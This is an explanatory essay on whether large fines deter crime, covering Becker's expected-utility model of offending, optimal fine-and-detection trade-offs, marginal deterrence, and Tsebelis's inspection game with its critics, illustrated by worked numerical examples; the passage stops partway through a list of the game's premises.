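# Do Large Fines Deter Crime? The Inspection Game and the Evidence on Punishment

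## Deterrence and Becker's model of the rational offender

Deterrence is the reduction in offending caused by the threat of punishment. Punishment can also lower crime in other ways. Prison keeps offenders off the street while they serve their time, and some sentences aim to reform offenders. A parking fine does neither, so if it reduces illegal parking, it does so because drivers would rather not pay it. This makes fines useful for studying deterrence on its own.

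If a city quadruples the fine for illegal parking, people usually expect fewer cars to be parked illegally, as the standard economic model of crime predicts. In a rival model from game theory, the wardens make fewer rounds and the number of illegally parked cars stays the same.

Both models use the same quantities. Certainty is the probability that the authorities detect and punish an offence. Severity is the size of the punishment, such as the amount of a fine. Multiplying the two gives the expected fine, so a driver with a one in ten chance of a 100-dollar ticket faces an expected fine of 10 dollars. Elasticity measures how strongly offenders respond to a change in either. If a 10 per cent rise in the fine cuts offences by 3 per cent, the elasticity of offences with respect to the fine is 0.3 (strictly minus 0.3, but writers on crime usually drop the sign). When criminologists ask whether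 certainty deters more than severity, they are comparing two elasticities.

The comparison predates Becker. In the eighteenth century the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a harsher one with some hope of escape, and that a punishment need only outweigh what the offender expects to gain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave a numerical example in *The Rationale of Punishment*. If a crime yields £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two, the punishment must be worth £20, because an even chance of losing £10 weighs no more than a certain loss of £5.

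### The offender's decision

Economists hardly touched the subject for well over a century after Bentham, according to *Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the theory by Polinsky and Shavell (1998). Gary Becker (1974) took it up again in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. He proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and effort would yield elsewhere. In his view, a theory of crime needs no special psychology of criminals, because they differ from other people in their benefits and costs but not in their basic motivation. He used "crime" broadly to include tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery.

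Utility is the economist's word for how much an outcome is worth to someone, and expected utility is the average of those worths, each weighted by its probability. Write q for the probability that the offender pays, F for the fine (or the sum of money that would hurt as much as some other punishment), Y for the income from the offence, and U for the function that turns income into utility. Becker's formula is then

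EU = q · U(Y − F) + (1 − q) · U(Y).

With probability q the offender ends up with the income less the fine, Y − F, and otherwise keeps all of Y. Raising q makes the worse outcome more likely, and raising F makes it worse. Either change lowers the expected utility of the offence and so should reduce the number of offences. Y includes psychic income as well as money, so the model can also cover offences committed for thrill or out of spite. Becker added in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), that moral scruples keep many people from committing crimes even when they are profitable and carry no danger of detection.

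The formula is simpler for a risk-neutral offender, meaning someone who values a gamble at its average payoff. The offender breaks the rule if the gain from the offence, g, is larger than the expected fine, qF, and otherwise obeys.

Suppose an offence brings a gain of 5 units of money and the inspection rate q is one half. With a fine of 6, the offender pays 3 on average and comes out 2 ahead, despite losing 1 each time the inspector turns up. With a fine of 25, the offender pays 12.5 on average and comes out 7.5 behind. The offender breaks even on average when the fine is 10, twice the gain, as in Bentham's case of the even chance.

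A single offender stops offending once the expected fine exceeds the gain from the offence. Raising the fine from 6 to 9 doesn't change the decision, and neither does raising it from 25 to 100. Across a population, crime falls smoothly as fines rise because people gain different amounts from offending. Suppose these gains are spread evenly between 0 and 20. With an expected fine of 3, everyone with a gain above 3 offends, which is 85 per cent of people. With an expected fine of 12.5, the share drops to 37.5 per cent. Becker's "supply of offences" is a sum of this kind over everyone in society, and it depends on q, F and other factors such as legal wages and education. In this classical model of crime, quadrupling the fine reduces crime as long as q stays at one half.

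### Why certainty might deter more than severity

In the risk-neutral version only the product qF matters, so a 10 per cent rise in the inspection rate and a 10 per cent rise in the fine have the same effect. Becker knew that people with experience of the courts thought otherwise. He quoted a British judge, Lord Shawness: "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." As far as Becker could tell, none of the prominent theories of crime helped explain why certainty should matter more.

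His own explanation was the offender's attitude to risk. Compare what a small percentage rise in q does to expected utility with what the same percentage rise in F does. After cancelling common terms, the comparison comes down to two slopes:

[U(Y) − U(Y − F)] / F against U′(Y − F).

Whether severity or certainty deters more depends on how the offender's average loss of utility per unit of fine compares with the loss from the last unit. For a risk-averse person, each further unit hurts more than the one before, so the loss from the last unit is above the average and severity deters more. For a person who likes risk, each further unit hurts less, so the loss from the last unit is below the average and certainty deters more.

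A small example illustrates the difference. Three people each have 20 units of wealth and can commit an offence that gains them 5. The fine starts at 10 and the inspection rate at 25 per cent, then either the inspection rate or the fine is doubled. Utility equals wealth for the risk-neutral person, the square root of wealth for the risk-averse person, and the square of wealth for the risk lover.

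| | Obeys the law | Offends: F = 10, q = 25% | Offends: inspection rate doubled (F = 10, q = 50%) | Offends: fine doubled (F = 20, q = 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 20 | 22.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Risk-averse | 4.47 | 4.72 | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Risk lover | 400 | 525 | 425 | 475 |

The risk-neutral, risk-averse and risk-loving person all offend at first. Doubling either the fine or the chance of inspection makes the risk-neutral person indifferent between offending and complying. Either change stops the risk-averse person, though the heavier fine makes offending less attractive to them than the extra inspections do. The risk lover keeps offending in both cases, but the extra inspections reduce the appeal more. Becker therefore concluded that if certainty of punishment deters more than severity, offenders must on balance like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

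Crime does not pay for risk lovers, in the sense that on average they earn less from it than they could in safer legal work. Suppose the inspection rate in the example rises to 30 per cent while the fine stays at 20. The risk lover still offends, because offending gives a utility of 445 against 400 for obeying, but ends up with 19 units of wealth on average, compared with 20 from obeying. In Becker's model, whether crime pays therefore depends on the offender's taste for risk, not on how good the police are.

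Becker cited two studies, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, of seven serious crimes across American states. In both, higher conviction rates and heavier punishments were associated with fewer offences, the effect of conviction usually exceeded that of punishment, and both elasticities were generally below one. These results fit his theory, but he inferred offenders' taste for risk from the pattern he wanted to explain instead of measuring it, and other causes would produce the same pattern. Polinsky and Shavell name two for prison sentences. The first years may hurt most, because of brutal treatment or the stigma of having been in prison at all, and people care less about years far in the future. Either cause would make a sentence twice as long less than twice as frightening, even to offenders who do not like risk.

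### The case for a high fine and few inspections

Most of Becker's essay is about what the state should do. He observed that if the state cared only about stopping crime, it could push the probability of conviction close to one and set the punishment above the offender's gain. But police and courts cost money, and so do many punishments. He therefore wrote down the total loss that crime causes to society and asked which policy minimizes it. The loss has three parts, which are the harm from offences less the gain to offenders, the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of carrying out the punishments.

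The social cost of punishment depends on its kind. Prison takes away the offender's earnings and freedom, and the public must also pay for guards, buildings and food. A fine transfers money from the offender to the public, so apart from the expense of collecting it, its social cost is about zero. A state should therefore use fines as far as possible before it resorts to prison, a rule Bentham had already noted.

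In the simplest case, where detection is certain and free, Becker argues that the fine should equal the harm. People will then commit the offence only if they gain more from it than others lose. Oddly, this implies that some offences ought to happen. A surgeon late for an emergency operation may gain more from a forbidden parking space than other drivers lose, and a fine equal to the harm lets her pay and take the space. Becker drew the same conclusion for restraints of trade among companies. If a restraint did more good than harm, the firms would pay their fine and carry on.

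Critics called such fines immoral because they put a price on crime. Becker replied that every punishment does this, and that six months in jail is also a price for stealing a car, measured in time, which is less convenient than money. He cited a newspaper cartoon of a police car with a sign telling drivers to pick a speed they could afford, at five dollars for each mile per hour over the limit.

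Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, which builds on Becker's essay, was less willing to count the offender's gain as a gain to society. He asked what evidence there is that society values the pleasure someone takes in murder, rape or arson. The objection is a good one, but it changes Becker's conclusions less than one might expect. Where harm always exceeds gain, Becker's formula already calls for punishments high enough to stop every offence, so long as catching offenders costs nothing. Polinsky and Shavell note that leaving out offenders' gains would preserve most of the theory's conclusions and mainly make the recommended punishments and enforcement heavier.

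Detection is rarely certain, so the fine has to make up for the offenders who get away. The optimal fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25 per cent chance of detection. The fine should be $4,000, which makes the expected fine $1,000, equal to the harm. If imposing the fine costs the state $500, the fine should rise by that amount to $4,500.

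So far the probability of detection has been fixed, but Becker's more famous result comes from letting the state choose it as well as the fine. If the state raises the fine for the $1,000 act from $4,000 to $10,000 and cuts the probability of detection from 25 to 10 per cent, the expected fine is still $1,000. A risk-neutral offender sees no difference, and the state saves most of what it was spending on detection. In the running example, a fine of 25 with a 50 per cent inspection rate has the same expected value as a fine of 125 with a 10 per cent rate, and the second policy needs a fifth of the inspections. By the same reasoning, the state can keep raising the fine and cutting detection until it reaches the largest fine that anyone can pay.

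Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, call this conclusion the Becker proposition and quote Serge-Christophe Kolm's summary of its extreme form, "hang offenders with probability zero". They also checked whether it depends on Becker's assumption that people maximise expected utility, which decades of experiments have contradicted. The proposition still held under rank-dependent utility, in which people weigh probabilities unevenly, and under cumulative prospect theory, in which people also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. Any flaw in the proposition therefore probably lies outside the expected-utility assumption.

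The advice is also politically appealing because it saves money on police. Becker observed that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals very harshly but caught few of them. He suspected steady pressure on governments to keep police spending down and compensate by severely punishing the few criminals they caught.

The best policy also depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. If offenders like risk, a rare heavy fine deters them less than a frequent moderate one with the same average, as the table shows, and Becker accepted that the best policy then usually has a middling fine and a middling probability. If offenders dislike risk, the rare heavy fine deters them more, and he thought this strengthened the case for it. Polinsky and Shavell reach a different conclusion for risk-averse people because they count the risk that offenders bear as a social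 cost. Some people will still commit the offence, and a small chance of ruin is a burden on them. This burden also reduces the state's revenue, because the heavier fine deters people more and the state must lower the expected fine to hold deterrence constant. If people are risk-averse enough, this loss outweighs what the state saves on detection.

Even with risk-neutral offenders, the best policy leaves some offences undeterred. Suppose the fine is at its maximum and the expected fine equals the harm. Lowering the detection rate slightly would then save money at almost no loss to society, because the gains of the people no longer deterred would about equal the harm they do. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the expected fine should be somewhat below the harm.

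### What keeps fines below the maximum

In real penalty codes, most fines are far smaller than offenders' total wealth, and they vary by offence. Economists have found several reasons for this within Becker's model.

People cannot pay more than they have, whatever fine the law sets. If an offender gains 5 from a crime and can pay at most 8, any fine above 8 is in effect a fine of 8. At an inspection rate of 50 per cent, the expected fine is then 4, which is less than the gain, so raising the fine further will not deter the offender. Deterrence requires an inspection rate above 62.5 per cent. Becker recognised that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and he recommended payment by instalments, with prison or other punishments for the remainder.

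Another remedy is to fine the risky act instead of waiting for the disaster. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a firm keeps toxic chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10 per cent chance of rupturing, and a spill would do $10 million of harm. If the firm is fined only after a spill, the fine has to be $10 million, which the firm may not have. A fine for using the tank only has to be $1 million, provided someone inspects the tank.

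Bentham and Becker disagreed about whether fines should rise with wealth among offenders who can pay, because they had different aims. Bentham wanted the punishment to weigh equally on everyone. A sum that a rich man would not feel could ruin a poor one, so he wanted fines in proportion to the offender's fortune. Becker wanted to charge everyone the same price for the same harm. A badly parked car does the same harm whoever owns it, so if the purpose of the fine is to make drivers take account of that harm, the fine should be the same too.

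Courts also make mistakes, and mistakes weaken deterrence in both directions. Suppose that inspectors check half the population, that the fine is 12, and that the gain from the offence is still 5. With perfect courts the expected fine is 6 and nobody offends. Now let the courts wrongly clear 20 per cent of the guilty people who come before them and wrongly convict 10 per cent of the innocent. A guilty person expects to pay 4.8. An innocent person expects to pay 0.6. Obeying the law therefore saves only 4.2, which is less than 5, and crime pays again. In general an offender breaks the rule if

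g > (1 − e₁ − e₂) · qF,

where e₁ is the share of guilty people who go free and e₂ the share of innocent people whom the courts convict.

The state can make up the loss with a larger fine, and Polinsky and Shavell find that the maximal fine remains the best one for risk-neutral people. Risk aversion changes the result because law-abiding people now also risk being fined. With a fine of 25 and inspections half the time, one innocent person in twenty pays 25, while with a fine of 125 and inspections a tenth of the time, one in a hundred pays 125. The average burden is the same, but risk-averse people find the second arrangement much worse. Since the law-abiding usually far outnumber offenders, sparing them this risk can justify a much lower fine. Becker also suggested that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh, in which case raising F makes convictions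 harder and more expensive to obtain.

If every offence carries the maximal penalty, a person who has decided to commit one has no reason to choose a lesser one. Beccaria and Bentham both saw this. In Bentham's example, burglars who face the same punishment for theft as for theft with murder have a motive to kill, since killing a witness improves their chance of getting away. Stigler gave the idea its modern name, marginal deterrence, meaning the extra deterrence from punishing the greater offence more than the lesser. His example was a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars and "had just as well take $5,000".

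A fine that rises with the harm gives an offender a reason to do less of it. Polinsky and Shavell describe a polluter who does $100 of damage with every gallon of waste. If the expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, each extra gallon adds $100 to the expected fine, which equals the damage it does.

Marginal deterrence is the best-known objection to maximal fines, but it is weaker than it first looks. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) sets out two replies from earlier work. One is that the state can make punishment more certain for worse crimes without changing its severity. It might assign more detectives to kidnappings that end in murder than to other kidnappings, and keep the maximal penalty for both. The other is that reducing penalties for lesser crimes encourages those crimes. A lower penalty for armed robbery gives robbers a reason not to kill, but it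 also makes armed robbery more attractive to people who would otherwise not commit it.

The reply about detectives works only where the authorities can vary detection from one offence to the next, and often they cannot. An officer at the roadside is equally likely to detect littering, speeding and running a red light. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent and the largest possible fine is $10,000. An offence that does $100 of harm should carry a fine of $1,000, and one that does $1,000 of harm should carry the maximum. An offence that does $5,000 of harm also carries the maximum, but the expected fine is only $1,000, so it is underdeterred. The state could save money by taking officers off the road and raising the fine for littering, but this would further weaken deterrence of the most harmful offences, whose fines cannot rise. Polinsky and Shavell therefore conclude that where one patrol covers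 many offences, fines should rise with harm and reach the maximum only for the worst. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied a similar case in which every level of an activity is monitored equally. In their analysis, the expected penalty for milder acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and some very minor acts should be legal.

### Where the inspection rate comes from

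In all of these refinements, as in Becker's original model, the offender takes q and F as given and decides whether to offend. The state chooses q through its budget for police and courts, but it chooses only once, and q is fixed from then on. No one in the model decides day by day whether to inspect.

Becker came close to a different model, in which the police also choose strategically, on the day he first thought about crime. He was driving to Columbia University in the 1960s to examine a student in economic theory, and he was late. He weighed the price of a parking lot against the size of the fine and the chance of a ticket, and parked illegally on the street. As he walked to the examination room, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation about drivers like him. In his Nobel lecture, Becker recalled that he opened the examination by asking the student to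 work out the best behaviour for both the offenders and the police, which he had not yet done himself.

Working out both at once is a problem for game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A football penalty kick illustrates its methods. The kicker shoots to one side, and the goalkeeper has to dive at practically the same moment, before seeing where the ball is going. Suppose the kicker is stronger on one side. If the keeper dives the wrong way, the kicker scores 90 per cent of the time. If the keeper dives the right way, the kicker scores 70 per cent of the time on the strong side and 50 per cent on the weak side.

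A player's best response is the choice that serves them best given what the other player does. If the keeper always dives to the strong side, the kicker's best response is to shoot to the weak side. But the keeper's best response to that is to dive to the weak side, after which the kicker should go back to the strong side, and the cycle repeats. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a situation in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone. No pair of fixed choices in the penalty kick is a Nash equilibrium.

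The players can reach an equilibrium only by being unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random with set probabilities, such as diving to the strong side two times in three. If the keeper does this, a shot to the strong side meets the keeper two-thirds of the time and a shot to the weak side one-third of the time, but both score about 77 per cent of the time overall. The kicker then has no reason to prefer either side. If the kicker also picks the strong side two times in three, the keeper is equally indifferent, and neither can do better by changing. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, at rates that leave the other indifferent between the options. At any other rate, the opponent could gain by favouring one side. If the keeper always dived to the strong side, for example, the kicker could score 90 per cent of the time by shooting to the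 weak side.

Real players come close to this. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, tested the theory on kicks in professional matches. He found that players' success rates did not differ statistically significantly between sides, as indifference requires, and that their choices showed no pattern from one kick to the next. *Stop Guessing* (2025), a paper on how goalkeepers should play penalties, reports that his data covered 1,417 penalties from 1995 to 2000. It also reports that Tuyls and colleagues later confirmed the result on 12,399 kicks from 2011 to 2017, although they found that the best mixture depends on a player's style.

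An offender does best to break the rule when nobody is checking, and an officer with other work to do does best to check only when someone is likely to be breaking it. Each would take advantage of the other's fixed habits. On these grounds, the political scientist George Tsebelis objected in 1989 that nobody can raise the fine F and expect the probability of inspection q to stay the same.

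## The inspection game: why the fine drops out of the crime rate

Tsebelis used a type of inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to pay for an inspection that would reveal it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to the Cold War arms control problems of the 1960s. In an early example, Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), the inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a treaty on military production, or earth tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. Suppose she has one visit to make in two days. If she always goes on the first day, the other country can cheat safely on the second, and if she always waits, it can cheat on the first, so she has to be unpredictable, like the goalkeeper facing a penalty.

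In *Inspection and crime prevention*, Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) credit Tsebelis with the first use of inspection games in criminal justice, although Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde had treated tax compliance as a game in 1986. Dresher's inspector has a fixed number of visits and decides only how to use them, whereas Tsebelis's police can also choose to inspect less when an inspection isn't worth its cost.

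### Rain and police

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, named his objection after Robinson Crusoe, who lived as though he were alone on his island until he found a footprint in the sand. Crusoe then had to consider other people's plans, and he began to fortify his house.

Tsebelis compares someone without an umbrella deciding whether to go out when it may rain with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed when the police may be nearby. In both cases decision theory, the study of choices under uncertainty, recommends the option with the higher expected utility. On this reasoning, a heavier fine discourages speeding just as a greater dislike of getting wet discourages going out. But unlike the weather, the police respond to what people do, and if everyone keeps to the speed limit, they will turn to other work. Tsebelis calls treating the police like weather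 the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and he thinks the economic theory of crime developed by Becker and Stigler commits it.

One driver's decision has no noticeable effect on the patrols, so a driver is right to treat the chance of meeting the police as fixed. Tsebelis accepts this, and in some versions of his argument every driver behaves that way. But an analyst or legislator who raises the fine for everybody is wrong to assume that the patrols will stay the same.

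A good weather forecast helps everyone who hears it and harms nobody, whereas a leaked patrol schedule helps drivers at the expense of the police, who therefore have a reason to keep the schedule secret.

### The payoffs

The game has two players, an offender and an inspector, each with two options. The offender gains g from the offence and pays the fine F if the inspector checks. An inspection costs the inspector k, and catching an offender brings a reward r, which could be a bonus, a better chance of promotion or the satisfaction of doing the job. Each cell of the table lists the offender's payoff first and the inspector's second.

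| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Offender breaks the rule | g − F, r − k | g, 0 |
| Offender obeys | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

Tsebelis used more general payoffs and assumed only how the players rank them. The offender prefers to break the rule when nobody checks and to obey when somebody does. The inspector prefers to check offenders and to leave law-abiding people alone. In the notation here, this means the fine exceeds the gain (F > g), the reward exceeds the cost of inspecting (r > k), and both g and k are positive.

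In the running example, the offender gains 5 by breaking the rule and pays a fine of 6 if caught. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 5 and catching an offender earns a reward of 10. If the offender breaks the rule and the inspector checks, the offender loses 1 and would rather have obeyed. If the offender obeys and the inspector still checks, the inspector spends 5 for nothing and would rather stop. If the inspector stops, the offender can gain 5 by breaking the rule again, and the inspector can then earn 10 − 5 = 5 by checking. Whatever the two choose, one of them would do better by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium.

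### Solving for the two rates

As in the penalty kick, the only equilibrium is mixed, so each side's rate has to leave the other indifferent. Let x be the crime rate, meaning the share of people who break the rule. At an inspection rate of q, an offender who breaks the rule expects

q(g − F) + (1 − q)g
= qg − qF + g − qg
= g − qF.

Obeying always pays 0. The offender is therefore indifferent when g − qF = 0, which gives

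q* = g/F.

The star marks the equilibrium value. An inspector who inspects expects

x(r − k) + (1 − x)(−k)
= xr − xk − k + xk
= xr − k.

Not inspecting pays 0, so the inspector is indifferent when xr − k = 0, which gives

x* = k/r.

The fine affects the inspection rate but not the crime rate, which depends only on the inspector's cost of an inspection, k, and reward for a catch, r. If more than k/r of the population offended, inspectors would check everyone, and if fewer did, they would check no one. Crime can be stable only at k/r, where the expected reward from an inspection equals its cost.

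In the example, the equilibrium crime rate is 5/10, or 50 per cent. With a fine of 6 the inspection rate is 5/6, or about 83 per cent, and with a fine of 25 it is 5/25, or 20 per cent.

| Fine | Inspection rate | Crime rate | Expected fine for an offender | People fined, per 100 | Fines collected, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 50% | 5 | 42 | 250 |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 5 | 25 | 250 |
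| 25 | 20% | 50% | 5 | 10 | 250 |
| 50 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 250 |

In Becker's model, with the inspection rate held at one half, everyone in this example offends when the fine is 6 and nobody does when it is 25. In the inspection game, half the population offends at either fine, because inspectors respond to the higher fine by inspecting less until the expected fine again equals the gain from offending. Becker recommended a similar trade of heavier fines for fewer inspections to save the state money. Here the inspectors make the trade themselves, even if the legislature raised the fine to reduce crime.

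The number of tickets could also mislead the legislature into thinking the higher fine had worked. When the fine rises from 6 to 25, the number of people fined falls from 42 to 10 in every hundred.

The fine drops out of the crime rate only when it exceeds the gain from offending. If the fine is 4 and the gain is 5, an offender profits even when an inspection is certain, so everyone offends and the inspectors check everyone. Raising the fine from 4 to 6 therefore reduces crime from 100 to 50 per cent. Tsebelis allowed for such cases, noting that some regulated firms might break the law whatever the regulator did and take their chances in court.

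Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, gave the name payoff irrelevance to the general claim that, in a mixed equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs changes only the other player's behaviour. They pointed out that, even when both sides move at the same time, this holds only where the choices are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough. A rise in the fine from 4 to 6 is too large because it changes what an offender does when an inspection is certain. A rise from 6 to 25 is small enough because it leaves that choice unchanged.

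### After the fine goes up

Tsebelis argued that a heavier fine reduces crime in the short run, but that the police then notice and inspect less, and that crime returns. The table follows the example through these steps. The crime and inspection rates in the three middle rows are illustrative.

| | Fine | Inspection rate | Crime rate | Average payoff from offending | Average payoff from inspecting |
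|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old equilibrium | 6 | 83% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Fine rises, crime falls | 25 | 83% | 10% | −15.8 | −4 |
| Police relax | 25 | 10% | 10% | +2.5 | −4 |
| Crime returns | 25 | 10% | 60% | +2.5 | +1 |
| New equilibrium | 25 | 20% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

With the old patrols still in place, offenders now lose 15.8 per offence on average, so most people stop. Inspectors then rarely catch anyone and lose 4 per inspection on average. They cut back too far, offending becomes profitable again, and crime rises above its old level until the inspectors return.

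Tsebelis did not estimate how long this adjustment takes, which matters for testing his claim. A researcher who measures speeding a month after a new fine could find strong deterrence, while another who measures it some years later finds none. Offenders and inspectors might also keep overshooting each other indefinitely instead of settling down. Tsebelis argued that people who simply switch to whatever has worked better will reach the equilibrium, but that depends on how people learn, which the payoff table alone cannot establish.

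### Offenders who differ from one another

Rasmusen (1992) explained in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky* that each player's action in a mixed equilibrium only has to look random to the other side, so players need not randomize deliberately. A crime rate of 50 per cent could mean that every driver decides at random each day whether to speed, or that half the drivers speed every day and half never do. The game is the same in both cases, as long as the police cannot tell the drivers apart.

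We can therefore drop the assumption that everyone gains the same amount from the offence. Suppose gains range evenly from 0 to 20, as in the earlier Becker example. An inspection is still just worth its cost when half the population offends. These are the people with gains above 10, so the expected fine must be 10. Inspectors check 40 per cent of people when the fine is 25 and 10 per cent when it is 100, but the same people offend in both cases. If the inspection rate had stayed at one half, as in Becker's model, a fine of 25 would have reduced crime to 37.5 per cent and a fine of 100 would have ended it.

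Raising a small fine does deter crime in this mixed population. At a fine of 6, inspectors check everyone and 70 per cent of people still offend. The share falls to 60 per cent at a fine of 8 and 50 per cent at 10. Above 10, increases reduce inspections but not offending. City officials who had seen earlier increases reduce crime would have no warning that the next one would not.

Rasmusen illustrated the same logic with American football, where the attacking team either passes the ball or runs with it, and the defence prepares for one or the other. With his numbers, the attackers pass 4 times in 15, and the defence prepares for a run 60 per cent of the time. He then supposed that the attacking captain comes to dislike passing because he is jealous of the attention his receivers get. The captain still passes as often as before, but the defence, knowing his reluctance, prepares for a run 67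 per cent of the time.

The result changes if the defence cannot tell whether a captain is jealous and thinks both possibilities equally likely. Jealous captains then never pass, the others pass 8 times in 15, and the average is still 4 in 15. A player's own payoffs therefore affect which captains pass, but not how often captains pass on average. Similarly, a higher speeding fine may change who speeds without changing how many people do, if it frightens one group of drivers more than another and the police cannot tell the groups apart.

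### Rewarding the law-abiding and paying the police

Tsebelis applied the same reasoning to the view that governments should reduce crime by making honest life more attractive, for example through welfare policy. Let w be a benefit that everyone who obeys the law receives. The offender is now indifferent when g − qF = w, so

q* = (g − w)/F.

With a fine of 25 and a benefit of 2, the inspection rate falls from 20 to 12 per cent. The crime rate stays at k/r, or 50 per cent. Tsebelis concluded that neither rewards nor penalties change how many people break the rules at equilibrium, and that both reduce monitoring.

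Again there is a limit, because a benefit larger than the gain from crime would stop everyone from offending even without police. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report that Pradiptyo later rebuilt Tsebelis's game with evidence mostly from the United Kingdom. He agreed that heavier punishment reduces enforcement, but concluded that paying people who have no criminal record could in theory reduce offending. In the simple game above, a payment to everyone who obeys reduces offending only if it at least matches the gain from the offence.

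Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, recommends reducing crime by changing the inspector's payoffs. Doubling the reward for a catch from 10 to 20 cuts the equilibrium crime rate from 50 to 25 per cent, and so does halving the cost of an inspection.

Doubling the inspector's reward halves crime but leaves the inspection rate unchanged in the end. At the old crime rate, an inspection now earns the inspector 5 on average instead of nothing, so inspections increase. Crime falls in response until only one person in four offends and an inspection is again just worth its cost. The inspection rate then returns to g/F, because that is the rate at which offenders are indifferent.

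Heavier penalties are still useful in this account because they allow less monitoring. Tsebelis argued that senior managers who set an organisation's rules will want large rewards and penalties so that they can supervise their staff less often, though they may weigh this against the anxiety that harsh penalties cause. He extended the argument to regulated industries and to economic sanctions between countries.

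### Many crimes, and an error about uniqueness

Real offenders can choose among many crimes, and the police have to divide their time. Tsebelis claimed that his result still holds in this setting. In his game, criminals can commit any of n crimes or none, and the police can enforce the law against any one of them or stay idle. He relied on two general theorems instead of solving the game. According to his Theorem 6, a two-player game without an equilibrium in fixed choices has exactly one mixed equilibrium. According to his Theorem 7, changing one player's payoffs in such a game changes either which options that player mixes or only the opponent's mixture.

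Theorem 6 is false. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player has a penny and a dime and chooses which coin to play and which side to show. If both choose the same coin, they play matching pennies for 1 unit. If they choose different coins, each loses 1 unit.

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. When both players show the same kind of coin, the loser would do better by turning it over, and when they show different coins, either could win by switching to the other's coin. It is an equilibrium for both players to use only pennies, with heads and tails equally likely. Each averages 0, and a player who switched to the dime would lose 1. The same is true if both use only dimes. In a third equilibrium, each player picks both the coin and the side at random and loses one half on average.

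Tsebelis reasoned that each player's mixture must make the other indifferent, which gives as many linear equations as unknowns and therefore one solution. But the equations depend on which options the players mix. The pennies give one set of equations and the dimes another, and each set has a solution that is an equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, a new penalty might move the players from one to another, so it no longer makes sense to compare "the" equilibrium before and after.

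The error weakens his conclusion about crime less than one might expect, because ordinary crime games don't resemble the game with two coins. Suppose people can speed, park illegally or obey, and an officer can check for speeding, check for illegal parking or do neither. The gain from speeding is 5 and the fine is 10, while the gain from illegal parking is 4 and the fine is 20. Each check costs the officer 5, and catching an offender brings a reward of 20. In the only equilibrium, a quarter of people speed, a quarter park illegally and half obey, while the officer checks for speeding 50 per cent of the time and for illegal parking 20 per cent. If the city doubles the speeding fine to 20, the officer checks for speeding only 25 per cent of the time. Both crime rates stay the same, so speeders do not switch to illegal parking.

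Tsebelis's claim holds here only while the officer has time to spare. If the two inspection rates needed to keep offenders indifferent added up to more than 100 per cent, the officer could not meet both, and a heavier fine might then persuade some offenders to obey. Theorem 7 allows for this, since a player may change which options to mix. Tsebelis's summary, that changing penalties has no impact on criminals' behaviour, is therefore stronger than his theorem.

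Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reported the same result from two fuller models, one in which neither side fully knows the other's payoffs and one with multiple strategies. He acknowledged that other models led to different conclusions. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) addresses his criticism of economists with a model in which thieves and officers choose locations at random. The chances of arrest and conviction depend on both sides' choices, and officers divide their budget between patrols and investigations.

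### Critics and premises

The argument soon drew criticism in a 1990 exchange, *Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* The political scientist William Bianco argued for a repeated game instead of a single encounter. Peter Ordeshook objected that proper models of crime need more than two players, and he accused Tsebelis of technical errors. The uniqueness claim may have been one of them, since the exchange cites John Harsanyi's 1973 proof about the odd number of equilibria in games, which allows for three equilibria as well as one. Tsebelis defended his original analysis.

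Ordeshook's point about two players has some force, because a city contains many drivers and officers, along with courts, a council and a police chief. Tsebelis had partly answered it in 1989 by showing that the drivers need not act as a group. It is harder to treat the police and everyone above them as a single inspector with a single cost and reward. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, judged that Tsebelis's critique of decision theory had survived the commentaries, but found that payoff changes affect a player's behaviour in only some cases.

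The payoff table rests on five premises.

1. **Inspectors respond to crime.** They inspect less when offences become rare and more when offences become common.
2. **Inspectors cannot commit.** Commitment is an inspector's ability to announce an inspection rate and keep to it even when inspecting no longer pays. Tsebelis argued that his result survives when one side moves first, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen disagreed.
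3. **The inspector's reward does not depend on the fine.** If inspectors kept the fines they collected, r would rise with F and the crime rate k/r would fall.
4. **Both sides face all-or-nothing choices, and inspectors have enough capacity.** People either break the rule or obey it, and the police can inspect as often as the equilibrium requires.
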